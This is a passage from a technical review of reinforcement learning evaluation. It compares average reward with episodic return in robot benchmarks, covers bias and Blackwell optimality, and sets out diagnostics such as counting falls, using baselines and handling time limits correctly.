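One result from Ant also looks like standing still. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained robots with a second controller that takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region and tries to right it. With the smallest fixed region they tried, Ant fell only 4 times in training but earned 990 per attempt, just short of the 1,000 it could get by standing. They call this "very safe" but "useless". We can't tell from the return what the robot was doing, and the second controller, trained only to stabilise the robot, may have kept it standing for much of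 the time.

Ordinary PPO, with no second controller, earned only 259 per attempt on the same Ant, far less than the near-motionless robot. It fell about 37,600 times in 8 million steps, or once every 213 steps, which suggests an average reward of roughly 1.2 per step, compared with 0.99 for the near-motionless robot. But this estimate combines the return at the end of training with falls from the whole run, so it is uncertain which average reward is higher.

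The evidence that survival bonuses make robots stand still is thin. Mania and colleagues report the behaviour in a few sentences and don't count the runs in which it occurred. The direct test of different bonuses covers only one robot and one algorithm. The arithmetic is solid, but it doesn't show how often a modern algorithm gets stuck.

Designers still use the bonus. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training humanoids from human movement, adds a constant survival reward at every step to discourage ending episodes early and to keep the total reward positive.

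The DeepMind Control Suite avoids the problem because its attempts have a fixed length. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) compares the suite's Hopper with the standard one. In the DeepMind version, each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and a robot that falls over gets 0 from then on unless it gets up. But this makes the reward sparser, because a robot that falls early may spend the rest of the attempt on the ground, getting no reward and learning little.

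### A leg lift with both feet on the ground

A penalty for falling can also make a robot stay put, even without a survival bonus. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) tried to teach a simulated humanoid to lift one leg by rewarding it for following a hand-written sequence of joint angles. The reward also included a large penalty for falling, and the robot learned to keep both feet on the ground.

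The problem was the sequence, which put the robot's centre of mass 21 centimetres to the side of its supporting foot in the lifted pose. A robot that followed the angles exactly would have tipped over. Keeping both feet down and matching the other joint angles was safer and still earned most of the reward. This robot may have been close to the best score available to it, unlike a Hopper that stands still to collect its bonus.

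Bora's checks didn't detect that the robot wasn't really lifting its leg. Training moved on to a larger lift whenever the joint error, averaged over all joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians. The average was 0.06 to 0.07 radians, about 4 degrees, even though the hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59 degrees. Checking for falls didn't help either, because a robot with both feet on the ground doesn't fall. None of seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration produced a real leg lift.

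Bora then changed the sequence so that the robot leaned over its supporting leg, and added the angles directly to the motor targets. The foot now stayed off the ground for the whole motion, with no correction from the policy. This is one robot in one continuous line of training, but it shows that a robot can score well and rarely fall without doing its task.

### Staying at the goal

If an agent earns reward for every step it spends at a goal and nobody resets the environment, it can earn a high average reward by reaching the goal once and staying there. The designer may want this, as with a door that should stay shut. But the agent then gets little practice at reaching the goal, and may fail when someone puts it back at the start.

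*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EARL, a benchmark that measures average reward and episodic return separately. In its six tasks, simulated robots must learn with very few resets. The first measure is the average reward over the robot's lifetime. The formula is the same as for a fixed policy, but it uses the actions the robot takes while learning, including any taken only to explore. Dividing a policy's return by its episode length therefore won't give this number.

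The second evaluation puts the current policy in a fresh starting state and measures its return there. Formally, this is the expected discounted return, $J_D(\pi)$, and the algorithm's score is the total shortfall from the best possible policy $\pi^*$ over training, $\sum_t \left(J_D(\pi^*) - J_D(\pi_t)\right)$. In the experiments, Sharma and colleagues paused training every 10,000 steps and measured the undiscounted return over ten test attempts of 200 to 1,000 steps, which the robot didn't learn from. They also reported the final policy's return, which is the easiest figure to compare with the lifetime average.

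Sharma and colleagues illustrate the choice between the two measures with a cleaning robot. The lifetime average measures how clean the robot keeps a home while it is learning, and the return from a fresh start measures how well it can clean a messy home after training. They recommend the lifetime average for robots that go on learning where they work. They recommend the return from a fresh start when a robot needs many practice attempts and nobody will be available to set them up once it is in use.

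During training, the simulator reset each task only once every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. Sharma and colleagues compared four ways of using Soft Actor-Critic under these conditions:

- Ordinary training always pursues the task reward. For stability, it also treats every thousandth step as the end of an episode when it updates the critic.
- Forward-backward training alternates between doing the task and returning to the starting state.
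- R3L alternates between doing the task and seeking out unfamiliar states.
- VaPRL sets the robot a series of goals that start easy and become harder.

For comparison, they also trained an "oracle" with the frequent resets of a normal episodic task. The next table gives the results for two tasks. In one, a gripper has to move a mug to one of four places on a table, and in the other, a robot arm has to close a door. Both tasks give a reward of 1 on each step at the goal and 0 otherwise. The fresh-start scores run from 0 to 1.

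| Training method | Mug, lifetime average | Mug, fresh start | Door, lifetime average | Door, fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.012 | 0.32 | 0.373 | 0.00 |
| Forward-backward | 0.005 | 0.94 | 0.329 | 1.00 |
| R3L | 0.001 | 0.96 | 0.369 | 0.54 |
| VaPRL | 0.009 | 0.98 | 0.574 | 0.94 |
| Oracle | – | 0.80 | – | 1.00 |

On the mug task, ordinary training has the highest lifetime average reward and the lowest score from a fresh start. Its lead over VaPRL in average reward is smaller than its standard error of 0.004, so it may not rank first on that measure. The two measures disagree much more clearly when ordinary training is compared with R3L, which collected about a twelfth as much reward during training but produced a final policy that scored three times as high.

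Sharma and colleagues say ordinary training achieves good lifetime averages because it gives the robot an incentive to stay at the goal and keep collecting reward, while the other methods make it explore. This explanation fits the door better than the mug. In ordinary training, the door was shut on 37% of steps, yet none of the five final policies could close it from a fresh start. The arm had probably closed the door a few times and then left it alone. The mug was at its goal on only about 1% of steps, so the gripper can't have spent much of its lifetime there.

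The appendix explains why the robot has an incentive to leave the door shut. To practise closing the door, the robot must first open it, and every step with the door open earns 0 instead of 1. If the door is open for $k$ steps and shut for $m$ steps in each round of practice, the average reward is $m/(k+m)$, which is highest when the robot never opens the door. Forward-backward training lowers the average reward by design. The robot spends about half its time getting the door open, so it can hardly average much more than 0.5. It averaged 0.329, but it learned to close the door every time.

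The two evaluations don't always conflict. VaPRL beat ordinary training on both in the door task. R3L was the best reset-free method on both when a robot hand had to pick up a light bulb and when a four-legged robot had to walk to targets in a pen. In these tasks, the robot seems to have made up the reward it lost to extra exploration before its lifetime ended.

The fresh-start score also depends on where the robot starts. When Sharma and colleagues started the mug task from positions spread evenly over the table, the oracle's score fell by 37.4%, compared with 14.3% for forward-backward training and 2% for VaPRL. The oracle had practised mainly from the usual starting positions, while the other two had to continue from wherever they ended up.

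### Hovering near a target

In the door task, an agent stops after succeeding, but a small change to the rules can make it stop just short of success. Farrahi and Mahmood saw this when they converted Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, into a continuing task. The arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. In the original version, the target stays fixed for all 50 steps of an attempt. The reward on each step is minus the distance between fingertip and target, so the arm should get close and stay there.

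In the continuing version, the target moves as soon as the arm reaches it, which requires the fingertip to be very close to the target and almost at rest. With the old reward, reaching the target would lower the reward, because the new target is farther away. The arm could get a higher average reward by hovering just outside the required distance, or by staying inside it but never slowing down enough. Farrahi and Mahmood give this as an argument for changing the reward, not as an experimental result.

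Suppose, for illustration, that the arm takes 20 steps to reach each new target, averaging 0.1 metres from it along the way, and can hover 0.01 metres from a target. Reaching one target after another earns an average of −0.1 per step, while hovering earns −0.01.

If success ended the attempt, reaching the target would give the higher episodic return. The arm would lose 2 on the way and nothing afterwards, for a return of −2. If it approached the target in the same way but hovered for the remaining 30 steps, its return would be −2.3. But with a restart after each attempt, hovering would give the better average reward, at −0.046 per step against −0.1, because the longer attempts spread the loss from the approach over more steps.

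Farrahi and Mahmood replaced the distance reward with a reward of 100 for each completed reach. With the same invented numbers, reaching targets now earns 5 per step and hovering earns 0, so the best policy is to reach as many targets as possible.

Rewarding an event instead of a state wouldn't suit every task. If the robot in the door task received a reward of 100 each time it closed the door, it could raise its average reward by opening and closing the door repeatedly. This would give it a lot of practice at closing the door, but the door would often be open.

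*Arrive and Survive* (2026) tests a method for reaching goals safely on 12 simulated tasks. In its navigation tasks, a new goal appears once the agent reaches the old one, while in its walking tasks the goal stays in place. A reward for being close to the goal would suit the walking tasks, but in the navigation tasks it could lead the agent to hover near the goal without reaching it.

### Robots that freeze because they don't explore

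A robot can stay still for reasons other than its reward. Farrahi and Mahmood also trained the continuing Reacher with and without the simulator's usual reset of the arm every 50 steps, using the new reward in both cases. Without the resets, most of the ten runs failed or learned much more slowly. The arm often stayed in one position, or got stuck for long periods at the limit of its base joint.

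This looks like hovering, but it brought no reward. An arm that never reaches a target earns exactly 0 under the new reward, and the failed runs had low average rewards. The arm stayed still because it had stopped exploring. Over the first 200,000 steps, the states it visited varied much less than in the runs with resets. The resets regularly moved the arm back to the middle of its range, which gave it another chance to come across a target.

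Farrahi and Mahmood traced part of the problem to the critic. They removed the bonus for randomness from the policy's objective and compared two untrained critics, one given new random weights on every step and the other keeping the same random weights. With the fixed critic, the arm reached no targets in the second half of a 50,000-step run. This failure didn't occur with the changing critic. Soft Actor-Critic therefore seems to explore partly because its critic keeps changing. Once the critic converges on the data it has, the policy can converge too, even if the arm has never found a good way to earn reward.

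EARL contains similar failures. Sharma and colleagues trained Soft Actor-Critic on a simulated cheetah and a simulated fish, with 1,000 to 200,000 steps between resets. Both did worse as resets became rarer. Cutting off the critic's estimates every 1,000 steps fixed the problem for the cheetah, which can keep improving its gait as it runs, but not for the fish, which has to swim away from its target before it can practise reaching it again. In the main benchmark, the gripper in the mug task drifted towards the corners of the table even with forward-backward training.

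The four-legged robot in the pen shows how such a failure differs from occupying a goal, because it did badly on both evaluations, while the arm that left the door shut did badly on only one. With ordinary training, the robot's lifetime average was −18.2 per step, against −1.1 for R3L, and its final policy scored −1,041 from a fresh start, against −186 for R3L. The reward is mainly minus twice the distance to the target, so the robot must have spent much of its training far from it.

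The remedies also differ. Farrahi and Mahmood recovered the lost performance by making the policy more random whenever results got worse or stopped improving, and this also worked on a real robot that learned from camera images. More randomness wouldn't stop an arm trained on the distance reward from hovering. The arm might reach the target by chance more often, but each success would still lower its reward, so it would learn to hover again.

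## Equal long-run averages can hide a costly start

Suppose one robot takes 10 steps to shut a door and another takes 10,000, and each then leaves it shut and earns 1 per step forever. Both have an average reward of exactly 1. The slower robot misses out on nearly 10,000 in reward, but the loss happens only once, so it averages out to zero per step over an endless run. The two scores disagree here because average reward is unaffected by anything that happens only finitely often, not because of falls or episode lengths.

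Suppose two policies end in the same loop, which gives a reward of 1 per step. The first policy receives 1 on every step, and the second receives the same rewards except that its first is reduced by 100. After $N$ steps their returns are $N$ and $N - 100$, so they differ by 100 however long the run. Their rewards per step differ by $100/N$, which is 0.1 after 1,000 steps, 0.0001 after a million and zero in the limit.

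If the task restarted every 1,000 steps, the second policy would lose the 100 in every attempt, and its average reward (return divided by length) would be 0.9. The loss disappears from the long-run average only if the run never returns to the start.

The scores can also rank the two policies in opposite orders. Suppose the second policy's poor start leads to a slightly better loop, with a reward of 1.01 per step. It then has the higher average reward, but needs 10,000 steps to make up the 100 it lost at the start. Over a standard 1,000-step attempt, it collects 910 and the first policy collects 1,000. The first policy is therefore the better choice for runs shorter than 10,000 steps.

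### A goal followed by zeros forever

The extreme case is a task that ends in a state the agent never leaves, where every reward is zero. Every policy that reaches this state has an average reward of zero, as with the zero padding in an earlier section. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, explain that all the other states are "transient": the agent eventually stops visiting them, so their rewards don't affect the average.

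The same two researchers give an example in *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021). An agent starts in one corner of a two-by-two grid and has to reach the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, and one move in ten goes in the other available direction by mistake. An agent that always heads for the goal needs 2.2 moves on average. One that always heads away from it needs 20, because it arrives only by mistake. Their returns are −2.2 and −20, but both have an average reward of zero. (The published totals, 0.778 and −17, are each 3 higher than these move counts imply, perhaps because the program pays a reward for arriving that the description leaves out. The gap between the policies is the same.)

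Dewanto and Gallagher make the average depend on speed again by replacing the final state with a reset state, which gives zero reward for one step and then returns the agent to the start. On the grid, the direct policy now averages $-2.2/3.2$, or about −0.69 per step, and the other averages $-20/21$, or about −0.95. The direct policy does better because it more often reaches the reset, the only step without a penalty. If the restart took no time, both would average −1, as on the grid of Knox and colleagues, and the average would favor the faster policy only if arriving earned a reward.

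Suppose instead that there is no penalty for moving, reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and restarts are instantaneous. A policy that takes 10 steps to reach the goal averages a reward of 1 per step, and one that takes 100 averages 0.1. Both have an undiscounted return of 10 per attempt, so in this task only average reward distinguishes the faster policy from the slower one.

Restarting the agent at the goal, instead of ending the episode, can reverse which policy is preferred. Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning Near-Blackwell-Optimal Policies for Real-World Applications*, used a five-by-five grid on which each ordinary move gives a random reward averaging 4. The goal gives 10 and sends the agent to a random square. Going straight to the goal every time earns the best average reward, 5.2 per step. If the goal ended the episode, the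 agent would get a higher return by wandering the grid for an average of 4 per step. Schneckenreither left out the terminal state because Q-learning, a standard discounted method, would otherwise have given the goal the lowest value on the grid.

### Gain, bias and Blackwell optimality

Mathematicians have known about this blind spot since the 1960s and have defined finer criteria to deal with it. Dewanto and Gallagher trace the history. Ronald Howard proposed average reward, which the theoretical literature calls the gain, in 1960. In 1962 David Blackwell turned to discounted return with $\gamma$ close to 1, and showed that it splits into parts:

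$$V_\gamma(s) = \frac{r(\pi)}{1-\gamma} + h_\pi(s) + e_\gamma(s) .$$

Here $V_\gamma(s)$ is the discounted return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$, $r(\pi)$ is its average reward, and $e_\gamma(s)$ is a remainder that shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. (This form assumes that the average reward is the same from every starting state.) The middle term is the bias, the total amount by which the rewards exceed or fall short of the average:

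$$h_\pi(s) = \lim_{N\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} \big(R_t - r(\pi)\big)\right] .$$

In the opening example, the policy with the free start has a bias of 0 and the other has a bias of −100. Over a long run of $N$ steps, a policy's return is approximately $N\,r(\pi) + h_\pi(s)$. (If the rewards repeat in a fixed cycle, the sum keeps oscillating, and the bias is its average over a cycle.)

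A policy is bias-optimal if it has the highest average reward and, among policies with that average, the highest bias from every state. *Bias* here does not mean statistical bias. A Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest discounted return from every state for every $\gamma$ above some critical value.

One way to compare the criteria is to track how far a policy's discounted return falls short of the best possible one as $\gamma$ approaches 1. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) defines bias-optimality by this shortfall, and the other two rows follow from Blackwell's formula and definition.

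| Criterion | Shortfall in discounted return as $\gamma$ approaches 1 | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | Stays bounded, but may never shrink | – |
| Bias-optimal | Shrinks to zero | Counts one-off costs and gains |
| Blackwell-optimal | Is exactly zero from some $\gamma$ onwards | Also counts when rewards arrive, if the totals tie |

Classically, a policy that is optimal for all $\gamma$ close to 1 also has the best average reward, but the converse is false. In the opening example, the policy that takes the initial loss of 100 has the best average reward, yet it falls 100 short of the optimal discounted return at every $\gamma$.

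Dewanto and Gallagher use an example from Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook on Markov decision processes. In the first of two states, the agent can collect 10 and move to the second state, or collect 5 and have an even chance of staying. The second state gives a reward of −1 on every step forever, so every policy has an average reward of −1. Both choices collect 10 on average before the agent leaves the first state. But an agent that collects 5 at a time stays there for two steps on average instead of one, so it receives one fewer reward of −1. Its bias is 12, compared with 11 for the agent that collects 10 at once.

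Ranking by discounted return gives the same order only if $\gamma$ is above 10/11, or about 0.909. At $\gamma = 0.9$, taking 10 at once is worth 1 and taking 5 at a time is worth 0.91. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the values are −9 and −8.57, so taking 5 at a time is better.

When a task ends in a state that gives zero reward forever, the average reward is zero and the bias equals the episodic return. Episodic return is therefore the first tie-breaker in such a task, but policies can tie on it too. In another example from Puterman, two policies both collect a total reward of 2 before stopping, but one collects it sooner, and only the finer criteria rank that policy higher.

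In 1969, Arthur Veinott put the criteria in order, with average reward first, bias second and further terms of the expansion after them. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) describes each term after the bias as the bias the same policy would have if the previous term, with its sign reversed, replaced the reward. A Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal at every level of this order, and at least one exists if the numbers of states and actions are finite.

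These criteria only choose among policies that already have the highest average reward. A bias-optimal policy would therefore still accept a loss of 100 to enter the loop that averages 1.01. A designer who cares about a run of limited length needs to maximize the return over that run instead.

Dewanto and Gallagher also write that average reward needs no tie-breaker if the agent keeps returning to every state under every policy, as it may in a task with restarts. Low rewards at the start do recur in that case, but policies with equal averages can still differ in when rewards arrive. Suppose an agent in state A can either receive 2 and move to B, or receive 1.5 and then stay in A or move to B with equal probability. B gives no reward and leads back to A. Both choices average 1 per step and keep the agent visiting both states, but the first gives a higher discounted return from either state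 at every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

### A queue with two equally good limits

Ties like these also occur in less artificial problems. *An Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Computing Bias-Optimal Policies* (Mahadevan, 1996) tested an algorithm on a single-server queue, where the agent decides whether to admit each new job. Schneckenreither later used the same kind of queue, with jobs arriving as fast as the server can process them. Admitting a job gives a reward of 120, and each job in the system subtracts 10 per step.

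Admitting jobs up to a limit of either two or three gives the best average reward, 30 per step. With a limit of two, admissions bring in 40 per step and waiting jobs cost 10. With a limit of three, the figures are 45 and 15. Only the limit of three is bias-optimal, because the agent receives the payment for the extra job at once and pays for its waiting time later. At these rates, starting from an empty queue, the limit of three earns about 47 more in total over a long run, or roughly one and a half steps' worth of average reward.

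### Algorithms that break the tie

Mahadevan's algorithm learns a model of the queue and uses it to compute bias-optimal policies. Earlier average-reward methods couldn't guarantee such policies, because finding them requires solving at least two nested equations. Mahadevan found that the new algorithm used the queue much more efficiently than a method that optimized only average reward.

Schneckenreither avoided the nested equations with a method that stores its values in a table. It subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward and learns two sets of discounted values, one with $\gamma$ at or near 1 and one with a lower $\gamma$, such as 0.8. The agent picks the action with the highest value in the first set. If the values of several actions are within a chosen margin of each other, it uses the second set, which gives more weight to earlier rewards, to choose among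 them. Schneckenreither calls the method "near-Blackwell-optimal" because it finds Blackwell-optimal policies only if the user chooses the discount factors and the margin well.

On the queue, with the first $\gamma$ set to 1, the method averaged a reward of 29.88 per step over 40 runs, close to the best possible 30. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it missed the best policy in 12 of the 40 runs. Q-learning averaged 0.45 per step or less.

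The average rewards can't show whether the tie-breaker worked, though, because Schneckenreither tested each policy for 100,000 steps, over which an advantage of 47 comes to less than 0.0005 per step. The average queue length is more informative. It should be 0.67 with a limit of two and 1.12 with a limit of three, and it was 1.08 in the method's runs. Q-learning scored low because it failed to find a good long-run average, so its score is little evidence about bias. In a more direct test, a side experiment, Schneckenreither let Q-learning treat nearly equal values as ties, and it found the limit of two but never the limit of three.

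In principle, ordinary discounted training with a high enough $\gamma$ also breaks these ties, and *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) develops this approach. But how high $\gamma$ must be depends on the task and is hard to work out even when the designer knows all the transition probabilities and rewards. In the example with loops that yield rewards of 1 and 1.01, the threshold is 0.9999. Training also slows as $\gamma$ rises. In Schneckenreither's experiment on a small delivery task, Q-learning with $\gamma = 0.99$ needed 10.3 million steps to settle, while the new method needed 1 million.

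Dewanto and Gallagher built a method without a discount factor that changes a policy's parameters in two stages. It first raises the average reward until further changes make almost no difference, and records the result as $r^*$. It then maximises

$$h_\pi(s) + \beta \log\big(r(\pi) - r^* + 1\big) .$$

The logarithm falls steeply as the average reward drops towards $r^* - 1$, which penalizes giving up average reward for bias. $\beta$ sets the strength of this barrier and shrinks during training. Once $\beta$ is very small, the barrier does little to prevent losses of less than a full unit of average reward. That would be too loose for Hopper, where the two Soft Actor-Critic policies of Wan and colleagues differed by only 0.24 per step.

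Dewanto and Gallagher tested the method on six small problems, including Puterman's two-state example and the two-by-two grid, from 1,681 starting points each. It did at least as well as discounted training with $\gamma$ near its critical value, and better than discounted training with $\gamma$ much lower or at 0.99999. Discounted training failed at 0.99999, even though values close to 1 are preferable in Blackwell's theory, because the score it maximised, $(1-\gamma)V_\gamma$, is almost the same as the average reward when $\gamma$ is that high. In the two-state example, the difference in bias changes that score by only about 0.00001, too little to guide the learning.

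*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) proposes turning the search for a bias-optimal policy into a second average-reward problem. The method first finds the best average reward and estimates the optimal bias. It then restricts the agent to actions approximately consistent with both and solves the task again, using the negative of the estimated bias as the reward. The paper describes this step only conceptually.

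None of these experiments shows whether the gap matters in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent the policy and the values. Schneckenreither used tables and left a neural-network version for later. Dewanto and Gallagher's policy had two parameters, and they gave the method exact values instead of having a critic learn them. Deep average-reward algorithms already estimate something close to the bias. Zhang and Ross's critic learns it for the current policy, but their algorithm uses it to find actions that raise the average reward, not to choose between policies with equal averages.

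The standard robot benchmarks are poorly suited to showing this effect because they restart the robot at least every 1,000 steps, so any reward lost at the start is lost again after each restart. The door task of Sharma and colleagues is a closer match, since the simulator rarely reset it and the agents used neural networks. But the policies that ordinary training produced there never closed the door from a fresh start. Their average reward from that start is 0, which already ranks them below any policy that does close it, so this isn't a case of a fast policy and a slow one with equal averages.

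## How to detect the mismatch

A learning curve for either average reward or episodic return doesn't show whether the other would rank the agents differently. Both scores come from the same data, so detecting a mismatch mostly requires better logging. The log for each step needs to include each component of the reward and separate flags for falls and time limits.

### Two curves from one run

Farrahi and Mahmood noticed the diving Hopper because they plotted average reward and return for the same runs. Hisaki and Ono also used both measures on the same experiments when they tested RVI-SAC, their average-reward version of Soft Actor-Critic. They report the total return and, in an appendix, the return divided by the number of steps the robot survived.

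Dividing an agent's episodic return by its average reward per step gives its average episode length. For example, a return of 3,000 at 3.5 per step means episodes of about 860 steps. On HalfCheetah and Swimmer, no episode ends early, so the return and average-reward curves have the same shape and the agents rank in the same order on both. RVI-SAC therefore scores below the best discounted agent on HalfCheetah by either measure. On the four robots that can fall, an agent that ranks below another on return but above it on average reward falls sooner.

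The term "reward per step" can leave unclear how the rewards were averaged. Qiu, Yang and Cygan (2026), in *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, trained controllers for 100 simulated robot bodies and varied how far a robot could sink before a reset. They calculated the reward per step in each of 20 test attempts and averaged the 20 rates, so a nine-step attempt counts as much as a full one. Their score also leaves out the reward a robot loses when an attempt ends early. To check whether this mattered, they repeated their main comparison with the return divided by 1,000, which counts the missing steps as zero, and got the same result.

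Two good scores can still describe a useless robot if the reward leaves out what the designer wanted.

### Count the falls

The number of falls per 10,000 steps shows how an agent earned its average reward. The two Hopper policies that Wan and colleagues trained with Soft Actor-Critic had similar average rewards, but their reset counts imply that the continuing policy travels about 5 metres before falling and the episodic one about 22.

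Falls should be counted separately from resets, because a 1,000-step time limit produces ten resets in 10,000 steps even if the robot never falls. Some falls also trigger no reset. The standard Ant is reset when its torso drops below 0.2 metres, but Qiu and colleagues point out that the torso is a sphere of radius 0.25 metres, so an Ant can lie on the floor without triggering a reset. A low count on Ant therefore doesn't prove that the robot stayed on its feet. In their own experiments, the loosest cutoff had the same flaw for 28 of the 100 bodies.

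The strictest cutoff had the opposite flaw. Each robot starts slightly above the ground, and some sank past the cutoff as they landed, which ended the attempt. For 11 bodies, attempts lasted 20 steps or fewer on average, mostly because of where the cutoff was, although this looks like reckless behaviour. A simple way to find such cases is to send the robot no motor commands and see when it crosses the cutoff.

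On Atari games, the number of episodes depends on the software. Castro notes that CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 end an episode at each lost life by default, while Gymnasium and Dopamine end it when the game is over. The same Breakout policy could therefore produce five times as many episodes in one library as in another, each with about a fifth of the return.

### Compare with policies that need no skill

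Each score needs its own baseline. The diving Hopper easily beats a motionless robot on average reward but not on return, so comparing average reward alone would not have revealed the problem.

Baselines also reveal failures that are not obvious from the raw numbers. When Wan and colleagues let agents choose when to reset, DDPG's final Humanoid policy averaged less than the 4.6 per step that random actions earn under the usual resets. An average just below 4.6 would be excellent on Hopper, but on Humanoid it is worse than standing still, which earns 5.

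It's safer to calculate the standing-still baseline from the reward function. Switching off the motors doesn't give this baseline, because most of these robots need to balance. With no commands, 45 of the bodies that Qiu and colleagues tested were below half their starting height within a second. An agent that beats the baseline has learned something, but it may have learned the wrong thing.

### Go back to the original reward

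An agent trained on a modified reward needs a score on the original one, or a change of scale can look like a change in behaviour. If the log keeps the parts of the reward separate, this takes no new runs. For a Hopper trained without the survival bonus and with a penalty of 500 per fall, an attempt of $T$ steps that ends in a fall has

$$\text{original return} = \text{modified return} + 500 + (T - 1) .$$

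A fall after 190 steps and 5 metres scores about 125 on the modified reward and 814 on the original.

This check can't find a fault in the original reward. To find one, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends plotting each part of the reward separately, along with measures of task performance that the reward doesn't use. It also suggests calculating how strongly reward correlates with those measures across test episodes. On Hopper, that correlation could be misleading if all the episodes came from one policy. Attempts that go further get more reward, so return and distance would rise together even for a robot that always dives. The comparison therefore has to include different policies. Of the two Hopper policies above, the one with the higher average reward covers less than a quarter of the distance that the other covers per attempt.

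### Run past the time limit, and watch

A normal test stops at the time limit, so it can't show what would have happened after the robot's last movements. A test of up to a million steps, which Pardo and colleagues used for Hopper and Walker2d, would show that the "photo finish" leap ends in a fall. But it isn't quite a fair test of the agent that learned the leap, because that agent has never had to act after its time ran out.

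A long test can either stop at the first fall, which measures how long the robot lasts, or continue through the resets, which measures average reward. Even a long run without falls doesn't rule out occasional ones. Zhang and Ross's ten Humanoid agents completed a total of 100,000 steps without falling. If the risk was the same on every step, the 95% upper limit on their fall rate is about three per 100,000 steps, or one every 33,000.

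The rule for ending a test attempt also affects the result, so all agents need the same one. Qiu and colleagues compared training with and without resets after falls. When trained without these resets, bodies that had evolved on flat ground kept 55% of their reward if the test ended at a fall and 64% if it continued. The order of the three families of bodies was the same in both tests.

Recordings of a trained policy can show what behaviour produced a score. Wan and colleagues watched videos of their policies and found that, on a version of Reacher that never resets the arm, PPO's arm didn't reach the targets in most runs. The most useful episodes to watch are those with a high reward per step and a low return, rather than the best run. The recorded policy should be the one that produced the score. Qiu and colleagues hadn't saved their trained controllers and had to retrain some for their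 illustrations. Those illustrations show what such controllers can do but can't explain a particular score. A recording also doesn't show how often a behaviour occurs, so it can't replace the count of falls.

### Reading the scores together

In the table, "high" and "low" compare an agent with others on the same task.

| Average reward | Return per attempt | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
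| High | Low | Resets are profitable | Count falls and watch the second before each one |
| Low | Low | Learning or exploration has failed | Compare with random actions and see how much the visited states vary |
| Low | High | The reward pays for mere survival | Remove the survival bonus from the score and measure distance |
| High | High | No mismatch under these test conditions | Run past the time limit |

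These are first guesses, because a high average reward with a low episodic return can also come from an agent that stays at a goal but fails when it starts from scratch, like the robot arm that left the door shut. Counting resets distinguishes the two cases, since the arm needs hardly any.

The third pattern fits a robot that walks carefully as well as one that stands still, and the designer may want careful walking. When a robot does stand still, the survival bonus is not always the only cause. Pardo and colleagues trained PPO on Hopper with $\gamma = 1$ and no information about the remaining time, and saw it actively hold the robot in place to collect the bonus. Training in that setting was also badly unstable because of the way the algorithm handled time limits.

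### Time limits treated as terminations

If an algorithm treats a time limit as a termination, an agent that can't observe the elapsed time gets contradictory data. The same upright pose is followed by more reward in most records and by none in a few, so the critic learns a value in between.

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and always looks the same to the critic. With a limit of $T$ steps, each step appears to have a $1/T$ chance of ending everything, so the critic learns

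$$V = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma\,(1 - 1/T)} .$$

The mistake acts like a lower discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the correct value is 100, but the critic learns about 91 with a 1,000-step limit and 75 with a 300-step limit. At $\gamma = 0.999$ with a 1,000-step limit, it learns 500 instead of 1,000. The error is therefore largest for agents with long horizons, which a researcher would use to approximate an undiscounted score.

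The mistake can also change what the agent does. Pardo and colleagues built a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in another, and ended each episode after three steps. The agent with the mistake always headed for the nearer goal, even when it had no time to get there. An agent that was told the remaining time stayed put when it couldn't reach a goal. A third agent, which kept counting future value at the cut-off, learned to head for the goal worth 50 from everywhere, which is the best policy without a time limit.

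Mishandling a time-limit cut-off can look like a difference between objectives. If a continuing agent handles the cut-off correctly and its episodic rival doesn't, the continuing agent may score higher for that reason alone. In *Learning to Locomote*, correcting the handling helped a lot even on HalfCheetah, where falls play little part. The error can't be detected from the two scores alone, so someone has to check which flag the algorithm receives at a time limit, or correct the handling and train again.

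Retraining can introduce other differences. Qiu and colleagues retrained 30 bodies with no time limit and got a somewhat different ranking. But they couldn't attribute the change to the time limit, because they had also used a later version of their code, which by itself lowered some scores by a similar amount.

### Windows, reset costs and seeds

Averages over short windows are unreliable when falls are rare but heavily penalised. With a penalty of 500, one fall lowers the average of a 1,000-step window by 0.5. A robot that falls every 5,000 steps would have four windows with no penalty, then one with a much lower average. Longer windows reduce this variation, but during training they mix rewards from older and newer versions of the policy. It's better to stop learning and run the fixed policy for 10,000 steps or more.

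Including a reset penalty in only one of the two scores can create or hide a disagreement between them. Wan and colleagues report average rewards for DDPG on Humanoid that appear to include their penalty of 10 per reset. Without it, the continuing policy averages about 6.45 per step and the episodic one 5.72. With a penalty of 100, the same two policies, which reset 331 and 44 times, would average 3.14 and 5.29, so their order reverses with no change in behaviour. The label on a plot of average reward should make clear whether the penalty is included, and the return shown beside it should treat the penalty the same way.

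A difference between means over several seeds can be noise. On Walker2d, Soft Actor-Critic's mean number of resets rose from 76 to 198 when Wan and colleagues raised the penalty from 1 to 100, as if a larger penalty made the robot fall more. But the standard errors were 69 and 133, so the rise is smaller than its own standard error. Plotting each run as its own line, as Farrahi and Mahmood did, would show whether a few bad runs caused the rise.

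Qiu and colleagues estimated how much whole rankings would disagree because of seeds alone. They measured the correlation between single-seed rankings under the same reset rule, then adjusted for averaging three seeds in their final rankings, which raised the expected correlation from 0.73 to 0.89. Their rankings under the strictest rule and under no fall resets had a correlation of only 0.21, so seeds can't explain the difference.

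That reference doesn't apply directly to average reward and return, because both scores come from the same runs and so share much of their noise. A simple alternative is to resample each agent's seeds with replacement, recalculate both scores, and count how often they rank the agents differently. If they do so in nearly every resample, the mismatch probably isn't caused by one unusual run.

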